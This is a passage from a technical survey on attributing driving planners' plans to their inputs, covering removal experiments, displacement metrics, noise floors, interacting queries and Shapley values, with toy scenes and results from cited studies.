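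A similar conflict appears in models that write out their reasoning before they plan. In *CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark of causal reasoning in driving, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) probed two driving models and two general-purpose vision-language models on one scene, in which the ego vehicle accelerates straight through a green light. They used attention masks to hide the camera images, the vehicle's own history and the written reasoning in all eight combinations. In the four combinations that kept the reasoning, they replaced it with each of five invented versions, such as one calling for emergency braking and another for a left turn.

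With images and history both available, the reasoning channel gave these results:

| Model | Reasoning replaced by invented versions | Reasoning masked |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 (driving) | no effect on the path | no deviation from the recorded path |
| OpenREAD (driving) | no effect | some deviation |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (general) | no effect | degenerate path |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B (general) | no effect | degenerate path |

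A degenerate path is one that collapses to almost nothing or has no sensible structure. Masking the reasoning in the two general-purpose models changed their paths a lot, but replacing it with an order to brake at once left the paths unchanged. These models probably break down when the reasoning is missing, whatever it says, and Chembu and colleagues also attribute the collapse to brittleness. Masking alone would have looked like proof that the models plan from their reasoning. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two tests agree, which more strongly supports the conclusion that its reasoning didn't steer the path in this scene.

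The general-purpose models gave degenerate paths in six of the eight combinations, and the driving models only when all three inputs were hidden. An influence score computed from such a path would not reveal the breakdown, so an experimenter has to look at the edited plans as well as their distance from the original. The probe covers a single scene, relies on qualitative judgements and hides whole types of input, which is a far more drastic edit than removing one car from a list of fifty. It does not estimate how often single removals cause such failures.

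### Making removal less strange

One remedy is to remove inputs during training, so that the network learns to handle missing ones. Li and colleagues already hid some inputs at random when training DriveInsight, to discourage shortcuts, but they don't report which inputs or how often. Unfamiliarity with missing inputs is therefore a less convincing explanation for its poor driving without a route than it would be for a planner always trained with every input.

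Randomly removing queries while training a planner by imitation teaches it to guess what was hidden. Suppose training hides the lead car from a scene in which the recorded driver braked. The target is still the recorded path, so the network learns to brake using whatever clues remain, such as the low speeds of nearby cars. With enough such training, its plan for a gap approaches the average of what drivers did in scenes that otherwise look the same, which is the answer that conditional replacement would give. To learn how to drive when the car is absent, the network would need the path the driver would have taken without it, which the recording doesn't contain. A rule-based teacher such as the one behind PlanT 2.0 could in principle supply that path by driving the edited scene.

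Training with removals also produces a different planner. Guo and colleagues point out that PLUTO and PlanTF, two planners trained by imitation, drop the lead vehicle or hide the ego state during training so that the planner relies on them less. An engineer designing a new planner may welcome that, but an auditor can't use this remedy on a finished planner, because the scores would describe the retrained network instead of the one on the road.

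Retraining from scratch without an input removes the strangeness completely, since the new network never expects the input. Covert and colleagues list several methods that work this way. It suits inputs that exist in every scene, such as the ego vehicle's speed, or a whole class such as pedestrians. There is no sensible way to retrain a planner without one particular van in one particular frame. Retraining also asks whether the information is needed, which is a separate matter from whether the existing planner uses it. In the example with the light and the car, a network retrained without the light would brake for the car and lose nothing, and the light would appear unimportant. (Researchers also retrain models to check whether a ranking of inputs is right, which is another use of the same procedure.)

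The third option, realistic infill, leaves the planner unchanged and improves the replacement. A generative model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with something plausible, either in the image or in the list of objects. This is a form of conditional replacement and has the same drawback. If the removed car stood in a queue, the most plausible replacement is another car, so the plan will barely change. The experimenter can ask for empty road instead, but the data may rarely contain such a gap in a queue.

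For a finished planner, the most practical safeguard may be to repeat the measurement with several replacements. Guo and colleagues audited 81 frames of SparseDrive in minutes on one graphics card, so three further runs, using a mask, a background candidate and a query from another scene, would take little time. An object that ranks high under every replacement probably does affect the plan. If it ranks high only under zeros, the first explanation to check is that the zeros themselves caused the high rank.

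## Turning a changed plan into a score

After each removal, the experimenter has to reduce the difference between the original plan and the new one to a single number. The influence formula takes the square root of the summed squared differences. Most driving studies use other distances, and the choice of distance can change which object ranks first.

### Distances between two plans

Mean displacement is the average distance between each original waypoint and its counterpart in the new plan. Final displacement is the distance between the two plans' last waypoints. Researchers normally call these measures average and final displacement error (ADE and FDE) and use them to compare a predicted path with the one a driver took. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applies them to two plans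 from the same model, where "error" means only the difference between the plans.

Suppose a planner outputs six waypoints half a second apart. Without the slow car ahead, the vehicle accelerates gently, so each waypoint shifts forward more than the one before it. Without a parked van, the vehicle no longer swerves, so its waypoints shift sideways, mostly in the middle of the plan.

| Object removed | Shift of each waypoint (m) | Mean displacement (m) | Final displacement (m) | Influence formula (m) |
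|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow car | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.6, 2.3 | 0.98 | 2.3 | 3.05 |
| parked van | 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.5 | 2.80 |

Mean displacement ranks the van first, and the other two measures rank the car first. Squaring gives large shifts extra weight, which raises the car's score relative to the van's. The van scores close to zero on final displacement because the planned path ends in nearly the same place with or without the swerve.

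Displacement also depends on how far ahead the plan extends. A vehicle that accelerates by an extra 0.5 m/s² is 2.3 metres further along after three seconds and 10.2 metres after 6.4 seconds. *ReactBench-AD* compares models with horizons between 4 and 6.4 seconds, so it scores only the first four seconds of every plan.

Waypoints combine the vehicle's path and speed. PlanT 2.0 outputs the two separately, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez can measure changes in each. They compare planned speeds, which PlanT 2.0 derives from its third and fourth waypoints, and they compare paths by the mean displacement of the 20 path points. These points are a metre apart at any speed, so if a slow car disappears from the input and the vehicle only speeds up, the path score is zero. On a road with a second lane, PlanT might overtake the same car at almost unchanged speed, and then only the path score would show the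 car's influence. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez therefore use both scores. Since metres and metres per second can't be compared directly, they divide each change by the amount that noise alone can produce and keep the larger ratio.

A coarser measure records only whether the manoeuvre changed, for example from following to overtaking. The result is easy to explain to a passenger or a court, but it requires a rule for labelling plans. Manalu and colleagues label a plan as going left or right by the side on which it ends. Under that rule, two plans that end a centimetre either side of straight ahead count as different manoeuvres, while two that end three metres apart on the left count as the same one.

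If a planner produces several candidate paths, we can also compare the whole sets. Overlap could be the share of original candidates that have a close match among the new ones, say within half a metre. Suppose six candidates go straight ahead, and removing a query shifts three of them a metre to the left and three a metre to the right. The average path has not moved, so the distance between averages gives zero influence. The overlap is also zero, but zero overlap means that every candidate has changed.

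### When the planner picks another candidate

SparseDrive follows only the candidate path with the highest score. Suppose it scores "stay in lane" at 0.51 and "move left" at 0.49, and the two paths lie two metres apart on average. If removing a distant cyclist changes the scores to 0.49 and 0.51 without moving either path, the selected plan jumps by two metres. Removing the car ahead might shift every candidate by half a metre without changing their ranking, which would give the car an influence of only half a metre.

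The cyclist's score correctly describes the output, since the vehicle would have driven somewhere else. But its size comes from the gap between two paths that already existed. SparseDrive's collision check can produce similar jumps, because a shift of a few centimetres can determine whether the check rules out a candidate.

To detect a switch, one can compare each candidate with its own earlier version and record the change in scores separately. Another method is to average the candidates, weighted by their scores, before measuring the distance. In the example, the weighted average moves by 0.02 × 2 metres, or 4 centimetres. The average path would be unsuitable for driving, but the distance it moves reflects how small the cyclist's effect was inside the planner. Guo and colleagues measure influence on the selected path, so their scores for SparseDrive include any jumps between candidates.

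### The noise floor

A plan can also change when nothing meaningful in the input has changed. The usual size of such changes is the noise floor. An experimenter can't distinguish an influence below it from no influence.

PlanT 2.0 uses each object's place in the input list as part of the input, so listing the same objects in a different order changes the plan slightly. Deleting an object can have this effect too, if all the objects after it move up a place. For planners that draw their paths at random, a new random seed is enough to change the plan. Image editing adds noise of its own, because the repainted patch never looks exactly like the street that the object was hiding. (Separately trained copies of a planner can also disagree about which objects matter, but that is a difference between networks, not noise in one of them.)

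To set a threshold, the experimenter needs a harmless edit that resembles the removal as closely as possible, such as shuffling the list or repainting a patch of empty road. The experimenter applies this edit in many scenes and measures how much the plan changes each time, using the same distance measure as for the removal. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these changes, which for PlanT 2.0 is 2.0 m/s in speed and 1.5 metres in path.

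One harmless edit in a hundred still exceeds a threshold set at the 99th percentile of harmless edits. In a frame with 50 objects that have no influence, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, if the errors are independent. Using the 99.9th percentile lowers this to about 5%, but estimating that percentile takes thousands of harmless edits. A stricter threshold also misses more real influences, so a score below it doesn't show that the planner ignores the object.

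Manalu and colleagues subtract the noise in each scene instead of setting a threshold. They edit the reasoning that some driving models write out before planning. They then take the shift in the plan after an edit that changes the meaning and subtract the shift after a paraphrase. When they reversed the stated decision for one model, ORION, the plan moved 0.018 metres less on average than it did after a paraphrase. Without the paraphrase for comparison, readers could easily have credited the whole shift to the reversed decision.

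Blanking the cameras and measuring how far the plan moves gives a scale for large effects. For Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, blanking moved the plan by 3.28 metres on average. The most effective text edit moved it 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, a difference about a fifth the size of the blanking effect. Blank images are unfamiliar inputs, so the blanking effect is a rough reference and not a true maximum.

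It is useful to compare the effect of removing an object from an image with the effect of removing a similar object that should matter less. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) includes pedestrians within a metre of the vehicle's corridor, 5 to 12 metres ahead, and counterparts off the road. If removing either kind moves the plan equally far, the image editing itself may be causing the change, although the planner could also have learned to react to every pedestrian.

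*ReactBench-AD* reports the share of plans that move less than 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 metres, rather than relying on a single threshold. It inserts objects into real scenes instead of removing them. When a crossing pedestrian was inserted in the vehicle's path, 34.9% of the plans by AutoVLA, another driving model that plans from language and images, moved less than 0.05 metres.

### Averaging over random draws

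If a planner samples its paths, the experimenter can repeat each run with several seeds. The order of the calculation then matters. Suppose a planner's planned distance over the next few seconds is as follows:

| Seed | All objects (m) | Without the bin (m) | Without the bus (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| 2 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| 3 | 22 | 20 | 24 |
| average | 21 | 21 | 23 |

Measuring the distance for each seed and then averaging gives the bin an influence of 1.3 metres and the bus 2 metres. Averaging the plans first gives 0 and 2. A distance is never negative, so random changes in opposite directions add up when one averages distances but cancel when one averages plans. (The individual paths are still worth checking, in case the average hides a split.)

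Using the same seed for the original and the edited scene removes only part of this noise. In a model that writes text before it plans, one changed word can change the rest of the text, and with it the plan, for reasons that have little to do with the object. The remedy is to compare the plan's shift after a removal with its shifts between seeds on the unedited scene.

### Dividing by the largest score in the frame

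Guo and colleagues divide each query's influence by the largest influence in the frame:

Ĩ_i = r_i / (the largest r_j in the frame)

This puts every frame on the same scale from 0 to 1, so one cut-off of 0.5 can apply to all of them. But at least one query in each frame scores 1, unless no removal changes the plan, in which case the ratio is undefined.

| Frame | Influences (m) | After division |
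|---|---|---|
| busy junction | 3.0, 1.5, 0.3 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 |
| empty road | 0.02, 0.01, 0.002 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 |

On the empty road, no removal moves the plan by more than two centimetres, yet the scores match those at the junction. An audit that looks for high scores on irrelevant objects could flag a tree there, because the most influential object always scores 1, however small its influence. Dividing by the largest influence also makes an object's score depend on its neighbours. A car with an influence of 1 metre scores 1 on its own and 0.25 next to a bus with an influence of 4 metres, although the planner's response to the car is the same.

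To fix this, the experimenter either discards influences below the noise floor before dividing or divides by the noise floor as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do. In both cases, the experimenter also reports the largest raw influence in the frame next to the scaled scores.

Guo and colleagues also report "relative" plan changes on SparseDrive, which they don't scale to the frame's maximum. These average 0.046 for road users that could physically affect the drive and 0.005 for those that could not. If "relative" means a fraction of the plan's own size, then at a steady 10 m/s the first value means a shift of about 0.9 metres at each waypoint and the second about 0.1 metres. Such a fraction has its own drawback, because the same half-metre shift scores higher when the vehicle is crawling and its plan is short.

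### Removing 3,000 objects from Alpamayo 1's view

*What Do They See?* shows how large sampling noise affects a ranking. The researchers took the front-camera picture with the most detected objects (between 6 and 32) from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. An image generator painted over one object at a time, producing 3,062 edited pictures. For every picture, Alpamayo 1 sampled a set of paths, which the researchers averaged. An object's score was the mean displacement between the average path for the original picture and the average path for the picture with that object painted over. They ran everything three times with different seeds.

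The rankings changed a great deal from run to run:

| Measure, ranking by mean displacement | Result |
|---|---|
| All objects: kept their exact rank | 5.7% |
| All objects: moved by at most two places | 34.1% |
| Top-three objects: kept their exact rank | 14.6% |
| Top-three objects: stayed in the top three | 39.7% |

An object's best and worst ranks were 4.7 places apart on average. Ranking by final displacement gave similar figures.

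In a scene with 14 objects, about the average here, random rankings would give an object the same rank in all three runs 0.5% of the time. A top-three object would stay in the top three 4.6% of the time, and an object's ranks would span about seven places on average. If the published percentages refer to all three runs together, the rankings are more consistent than chance, but not nearly consistent enough to identify the most influential object from a single run.

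The researchers conclude that Alpamayo 1 rarely relies on a single object. That may be true, but random sampling would produce the same instability, and they report no comparison between seeds on the unedited pictures that would distinguish the two explanations. Averaging the sampled paths reduces the noise without eliminating it. If the endpoints of single paths scatter by 1 metre in one direction, averages of 16 paths still differ from one another by about 0.35 metres. The researchers averaged the scores from the three runs to get their combined ranking, but the remaining noise did not cancel because scores are distances, which cannot be negative.

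They also examined the vector that the model's language part passes to the part that generates the path. They sorted the removals by whether this vector changed by more or less than the median amount, and did the same for the accuracy of the best path. In about 17% of cases, the vector changed by less than the median but the accuracy changed by more. They infer that influence reaches the path by some other route, but different random draws in the path generator would also produce this pattern.

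Another of their statistics is also affected by selecting the largest score in a frame. In the average scene, the top object's score lay 2.43 standard deviations above the scene's mean, and in 148 of the 210 scenes it lay more than two above. They take this as a sign that one object, or one region of the picture, dominates. But the top object is the largest of about 14 values, so a threshold of two standard deviations, which suits an object chosen in advance, is too low for it. If all 14 scores were random draws from a distribution with many small values and a few large ones, such as an exponential distribution, the largest would typically also lie more than two standard deviations above the mean.

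Averages over classes are more reliable than single ranks, because noise matters less across hundreds of objects. Removing a bus moved the path by an average of 0.66 metres, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Among the 119 traffic lights whose colour the researchers could determine, red ones had an average influence of 0.76 metres and green ones 0.23, as one would expect if the model uses the colour. Noise still affects comparisons between classes if it is larger in some kinds of scene. Larger objects also tended to have more influence, perhaps partly because the image generator had to invent more of the picture.

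The ranking also put a tennis racket first in one scene, and in another it put a pedestrian who had already crossed above one stepping into the vehicle's path. A few absurd results like these are to be expected with 210 scenes and this much noise.

The second oddity may also come from the restricted input, a single still from the front camera with the other cameras set to zero. A still shows where a pedestrian is but gives few clues to which way that person is walking. Manalu and colleagues use four camera views for Alpamayo-R1, the research version of the model, and *ReactBench-AD* lists four successive frames from each of four cameras as the normal input of Alpamayo 1.5, the model's successor. *ReactBench-AD* warned of a strong shift from the training conditions when it gave Alpamayo 1.5 three cameras and wider gaps between frames, and a single still restricts the input much more. With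 so little input, the model may also spread its sampled paths more widely, which would make the ranks less stable. The results therefore describe Alpamayo 1 with most of its input missing, and only repeating the test with full input could show how much of the instability remains in normal use.

### A large change is not a worse plan

Influence is the difference between two plans, whereas accuracy is how closely a plan matches the recorded drive. Suppose the recorded driver covered 20 metres, and the planner covers 15 metres with a car in view and 24 metres without it. The car's influence is 9 metres, yet removing it reduces the error from 5 metres to 4. If the planner instead covers 18 metres with the car and 22 without it, the influence is 4 metres and the error stays at 2.

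For a single path, the error cannot change by more than the influence, as long as both use the same distance measure. A removal that hardly moves the plan therefore hardly affects its accuracy, but a removal that moves it a long way may improve the accuracy, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

The Alpamayo 1 data fit this well. Accuracy here is minADE, the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the sampled paths. In 49.3% of 2,975 removals, the closest path moved nearer to the recording. Among the 360 objects with an influence above 0.516 metres, the correlation between influence and change in accuracy was 0.03. (The researchers call these 360 the top quarter, though they are about an eighth of the total.) The biggest shifts may still have caused both the biggest gains and the biggest losses in accuracy, since these would cancel out in the correlation.

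In the most extreme scene, removing one car brought the closest path 2.49 metres nearer to the recording, and removing another brought it 1.90 metres nearer. The researchers suspect that the model relied too heavily on both cars. That is possible, but minADE counts only the closest path, so a single lucky draw could also improve the score. The recording is also an awkward reference for an edited scene, because it shows what a driver did with the car present. In the example above, the plan of 24 metres is closer to the recording than the plan of 15, yet it may run into the car that the experimenter painted out.

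A planner's accuracy can stay almost the same when the inputs it depends on change. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the road users that their audit had flagged in SparseDrive, the average error rose only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres.

To measure safety separately, *ReactBench-AD* checks the plans made with and without the inserted object for collisions in the scene that contains it. In one test of Alpamayo 1.5, the vehicle would have reached a standing pedestrian within 1.5 seconds if it had continued as recorded. Adding the pedestrian to the model's input raised the share of plans without an at-fault collision from 0.2% to 21.8%. When both plans ended in a collision, the average speed at contact fell from 20.8 to 10.5 km/h, so the pedestrian clearly influenced plans that still led to a collision.

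## Redundant and interacting queries

In scene B, two pedestrians stand in the road and the toy planner stops, yet each pedestrian has an influence of 0. If one is removed, the other's cap still holds the speed at 0. The speed rises to 15 m/s only when both are removed. The child in scene D also has an influence of 0, but there the reason is that the planner never responds to the child's query. Single removal therefore doesn't distinguish this child from a pedestrian who is enough to stop the vehicle.

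Lusvarghi and Gozalvez count an object only if its removal alone shifts PlanT's planned speed or path by more than the noise floor. If PlanT responds to two pedestrians as the toy planner does, neither would count, even though they are keeping the vehicle still.

### Redundancy, saturation and joint effects

The pedestrians are redundant because each alone is enough to produce the response. A single object can also be represented redundantly. For example, SparseDrive's planner can receive a second, weaker candidate for the same lead car, and zeroing the better one leaves the other in place.

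Scene A is a case of saturation, in which one query has already moved the output further than another could. The slow car holds the speed at 9 m/s, so the mailbox's cap of 12 m/s has no effect. An auditor who removes one query at a time would miss the shortcut in this frame and in every other frame where something else holds the speed below 12 m/s. Those may be most of the frames with a mailbox, since mailboxes tended to appear with slow driving in the training data.

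SparseDrive's collision check can saturate too. When two cyclists block the same candidate path, removing one of them leaves its score at zero.

A joint effect occurs only when the queries are present together. Suppose the toy planner has one more rule. A parked van caps the speed at 12 m/s because the vehicle has to steer around it, but the cap drops to 0 if an oncoming car occupies the other lane. An oncoming car alone sets no cap. In scene E, both are present, so the vehicle stops. Removing the van raises the speed to 15 m/s and removing the oncoming car raises it to 12 m/s, so their influences are 15 and 12.

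Those two influences add up to 27 m/s, but removing both objects changes the speed by only 15 m/s. In scene A, the influences add up to 3 m/s, and removing both objects changes the speed by 6 m/s. In scene B, the influences add up to 0, and removing both objects changes the speed by 15 m/s. An influence score is therefore not a share of the manoeuvre, and the scores in a frame add up to the total change only when the queries don't interact.

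### Adding one query to an empty scene

The reverse experiment starts from an empty list and adds a single query:

a_i = ‖ f(only i, e) − f(no queries, e) ‖

In scene A, this gives 6 m/s for the car and 3 m/s for the mailbox, which reveals the shortcut. In scene B, each pedestrian gets 15 m/s, and in scene D, the child still gets 0.

In *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019), Refaat, Ding and colleagues at Waymo and Google propose this measure for planners whose inner workings are unknown. They ranked road users to allocate computing power. Their own planner minimised a cost while respecting constraints that each road user imposed, so in their experiments they used a more direct method and recorded how far each constraint moved the plan.

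Adding one query is better than removing one for deciding how a vehicle should allocate its attention. The vehicle should track both pedestrians in scene B carefully, and removing one query at a time would give priority to neither. But adding one query at a time misses joint effects. In scene E, adding only the van lowers the speed by 3 m/s, and adding only the oncoming car doesn't change it. A vehicle that allocated its attention by these scores would neglect the oncoming car, even though that car determines whether the vehicle steers around the van or stops.

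An empty scene can also be an unusual input. City-traffic training data rarely contains a list with one entry, and in an attention step that entry receives all the weight it would normally share with others. In SparseDrive, an experimenter would have to neutralise 49 of the 50 candidates, so any artefact of the replacement would enter the measurement 49 times.

### Removing groups

One can also remove several queries together. For two queries, the interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the single removals:

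interaction = change without both − change without the first − change without the second

If a rise in speed counts as positive, the interaction is 15 m/s in scene B, 6 − 3 − 0 = 3 m/s in scene A, and 15 − 15 − 12 = −12 m/s in scene E. In these scenes, a positive value means that the queries mask each other, and a negative value means that they work only together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction for the internal parts of language models and extends it to groups of any size.

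It is hard to choose which groups of queries to remove together. Fifty queries need 50 single removals, but they form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If one run of the planner takes a hundredth of a second, the pairs take 12 seconds and the triples a little over three minutes. Those times are manageable, but larger groups may be needed. With three pedestrians in the road, removing any pair of queries leaves the plan unchanged, and with four, so does removing any triple. Fifty queries have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵, and running the planner on all of them would take more than 350,000 years.

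Knowledge of traffic helps narrow the choice of which queries to remove together. An experimenter might remove all pedestrians, everything in one lane, or all candidates whose boxes overlap. Grouping overlapping candidates is an obvious choice for SparseDrive, since it treats duplicates of a car as one car. Removing such groups reveals only the interactions that the experimenter thought of. Removing all pedestrians exposes the redundancy in scene B, but it would not expose the redundancy between a pedestrian and a red light when either alone would stop the vehicle.

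The influence of a large group is also little evidence about its individual members. A group of one pedestrian in the road and ten on the pavement may have the same influence as the pedestrian in the road alone. The experimenter then has to try smaller groups until every remaining member is needed for the effect. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is based on the size of the smallest group that has the effect, and it gives each pedestrian in scene B a value of 1/2.

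Conditional removal takes less computation. The experimenter removes one query or group, then repeats the single removals on the rest. In scene A, once the car is gone, removing the mailbox raises the speed from 12 to 15 m/s, so the mailbox's influence has grown from 0 to 3 m/s. Gong and colleagues rank parts of language models by this growth. For 50 queries with one removed first, their procedure would take 100 runs, two shared by all candidates and two for each of the remaining 49.

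They also prove that no score based on examining parts one by one in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a part that never matters. The two can match in their activation, their effect when removed and the output's sensitivity to them, and differ only after something else is removed. If we put the child from scene D into scene B, all three queries have an influence of 0 for this reason.

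Conditional removal needs a starting point, though. In scene A, the car is the natural first choice because its influence is 3 m/s. In scene B, every score is 0, so the experimenter has to guess what to remove first, perhaps beginning with the nearest object in the vehicle's path.

### Averaging over every order

Shapley values avoid the choice of groups by using all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953, in game theory, as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In this application, the participants are the n queries in the set N. Let v(S) be the result the planner gives when only the queries in S are present, measured against the empty scene. The Shapley value of query i is

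φ_i = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the queries in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the effect of adding i to the queries in S. The sum is therefore the average effect of adding i over all orderings.

For the toy planner, v(S) is the reduction in speed from the empty road's 15 m/s. In scene A, v is 6 for the car alone, 3 for the mailbox alone and 6 for both. With two queries there are two orders, each with a weight of 1/2:

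| Order in scene A | Effect of the car (m/s) | Effect of the mailbox (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| car, then mailbox | 6 | 0 |
| mailbox, then car | 3 | 3 |
| average | 4.5 | 1.5 |

In scene B, whichever pedestrian is added first lowers the speed by 15 m/s and the other lowers it no further, so each gets an average of 7.5 m/s. In scene E, the van gets (3 + 15)/2 = 9 m/s and the oncoming car gets (0 + 12)/2 = 6 m/s.

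| Scene | Query | Removed alone | Added alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slow car | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| A | mailbox | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | each pedestrian | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| D | child | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | parked van | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| E | oncoming car | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The Shapley values in a scene always add up to the difference in v between the full scene and the empty one, which is 6, 15, 0 and 15 m/s in the four scenes here. They are the only way to divide that total that also meets three conditions. Two queries with the same effect in every context get the same value. A query that never has an effect gets zero. If v is the sum of two other measures, each query's value for v is the sum of its values for those two.

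Since the Shapley values add up to a fixed total, redundant queries lower one another's values. Ten pedestrians in the road get 1.5 m/s each, which is below the 2.0 m/s noise floor that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found for PlanT 2.0. An experimenter who applied that threshold to each value would again conclude that no pedestrian mattered.

The value v must be a number, but a full plan is a list of coordinates. One option is to compute a Shapley value for each coordinate of each waypoint and take the length of the resulting vector. The values for each coordinate sum to the total change in that coordinate, but the queries' lengths need not sum to the length of the total change. Another option is to define v as the distance from the empty-scene plan, which discards the direction in which a query moves the path.

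An exact calculation for 50 queries takes about 10¹⁵ runs, as many as testing every group, so researchers sample random orders instead. For each order, they start from the empty scene, add the queries one at a time and record the change at each step. They then average each query's changes across the orders. One order of 50 queries takes 49 new runs, because all orders share the empty and the full scene, so 200 orders take about 9,800 runs.

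The changes along any single order add up to the exact total, so sampling creates uncertainty only about how that total is divided among the queries. For a pedestrian in scene B, each order yields either 0 or 15 m/s, with a standard deviation of 7.5 m/s. After 200 orders the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 m/s, and reducing it to 0.1 m/s takes more than 5,600 orders. That much computation is practical for a few frames in a laboratory but not in a moving vehicle.

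### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a fair way to divide money isn't necessarily a good measure of what matters to a model. Several of their objections apply directly to driving.

Duplicate queries can change the influence values without changing the planner's behavior. Suppose SparseDrive's detector passes on the slow car in scene A twice, each time with a cap of 9 m/s. The mailbox now affects the speed only if it comes before both copies, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value falls from 1.5 to 1. Each copy of the car gets 2.5, slightly more than half the car's old value. Kumar and colleagues derive this shift in general terms and point out that two audits of effectively the same model could reach different results because they counted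 its inputs differently. Merging overlapping candidates before the calculation solves this for copies of one car. Two cars in a queue are harder to handle because it isn't obvious whether they should count as one obstacle or two.

Frye and colleagues suggest averaging only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose a car has stopped behind a broken-down van, and each has a cap of 0. Ordinary Shapley values give them 7.5 m/s each, while averaging only over orders with the van first gives the van 15 m/s and the car 0. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causes. Another drawback for a planner is that the network may be responding mainly to the car, which is nearer, while the modified score credits the van for making the car stop, which happened before the network received any input.

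Unfamiliar inputs are another problem. The dispute over marginal and conditional replacement also applies to Shapley values, and Kumar and colleagues find neither version satisfactory. Against marginal replacement they cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but not on the odd combinations that an explanation program generates. Auditors of driving planners should take that possibility seriously. The objection is weaker for a list of objects, because most of the subsets contain about half the queries, and a street with half its cars missing is usually still plausible. It is stronger when the experimenter writes zeros into 25 of SparseDrive's vectors.

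Kumar and colleagues also doubt the condition about sums, which is much of the reason Shapley values are unique but has little intuitive appeal. One effect is that when a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the product, even if one is a hundred times larger than the others. The equal shares are defensible, because replacing any one input with its average makes the product zero, but they don't help predict what would happen if a particular input changed a little.

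Kumar and colleagues' last group of objections concerns what people want from an explanation. In their example, from the philosophical literature, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations, and this beetle has both. People tend to name the temperature as the explanation, since neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues say that dividing the outcome among all three conflicts with this preference. The conflict is mild, because the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which still puts the temperature first. Single removal gives 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation, which fully matches the preference. But in cases like scene B, where no single object was necessary, single removal leaves the explanation empty.

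A later paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for an input that matters to a prediction and nonzero for one that doesn't. A misleading zero can occur when an input's effects cancel. Suppose a stopped lorry caps the toy planner's speed at 9 m/s, and a worker beside the road caps it at 12. If the worker is waving traffic past the lorry, the planner chooses 12 m/s when both are present. Adding the worker first lowers the speed from 15 to 12 m/s, while adding the worker after the lorry raises it from 9 to 12. These changes average to a Shapley value of 0, although removing the worker from the full scene changes the speed by 3 m/s.

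Despite these objections, Shapley values can still help find hidden dependences, and in scene A they reveal the mailbox's influence. But the average is often less informative than the effects that went into it. The mailbox lowers the speed by 3 m/s when the car is absent and has no effect when the car is present. Its average effect is 1.5 m/s, but no edit to the scene changes the speed by that amount. An auditor who has already done the runs might as well report the largest effect each query had in any order, along with the queries that were present at the time.

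### Forecasters that mostly ignored their neighbours

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied Shapley values to trajectory forecasters, which predict where a road user will go from its own past and the movements of its neighbours. They wanted to test whether part of the models' success came from reasoning about how people and vehicles react to one another, as the models' designers had claimed.

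Their v is the error of the forecast, so an input scores well if it makes the forecast more accurate. To drop a neighbour, they cut the connection between that neighbour and the target inside the model, which has the same effect as deleting the neighbour from the list. They couldn't drop the target's own past this way, so they replaced it with the track of a stationary object. Since the neighbours change from scene to scene, they took the highest-scoring neighbour in each scene and averaged those scores over the dataset.

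They then added dummies, which are neighbours copied from another scene or moment, whose movements can't have affected the target. If a model uses its real neighbours sensibly, those neighbours should score clearly higher than the dummies.

On two datasets of pedestrians and other people moving through public places (ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset) and on nuScenes, they didn't. The target's past had by far the largest value, the best real neighbour scored close to zero, and a dummy scored almost the same. Cutting off all neighbours at once left the errors nearly unchanged:

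| Forecaster and dataset | Closest-path error with neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge, basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |

(Errors are comparable only within a row.) The basketball data track professional players during games, where everyone reacts to everyone else. On these data, the same kind of forecaster did use its neighbours, and real neighbours scored much higher than dummies. Trajectron++Edge, a version that Makansi and colleagues built to handle each neighbour separately, gained the most from them. Evidently the architecture could learn interactions, but doing so helped little on the street datasets. The basketball analysis led to the same conclusions when players were replaced with random ones instead of being deleted.

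Gains and losses in accuracy can cancel here, as they may have done for Alpamayo 1, so a value near zero doesn't show that a model ignores its neighbours. Makansi and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the best neighbour in each scene, but it can still affect the errors measured without any neighbours. Their result also concerns forecasters from five years ago. In newer forecasters, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) instead found, in *Super Agents and Confounders*, that neighbours have considerable effects whose benefits and harms nearly cancel.

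### Compensation inside the network

Redundancy can come from the scene, when two objects require the same response, but it can also exist within the network. Researchers have found that when they ablate one part of a language model, later parts often change their output, which partly compensates for the loss. They call this self-repair.

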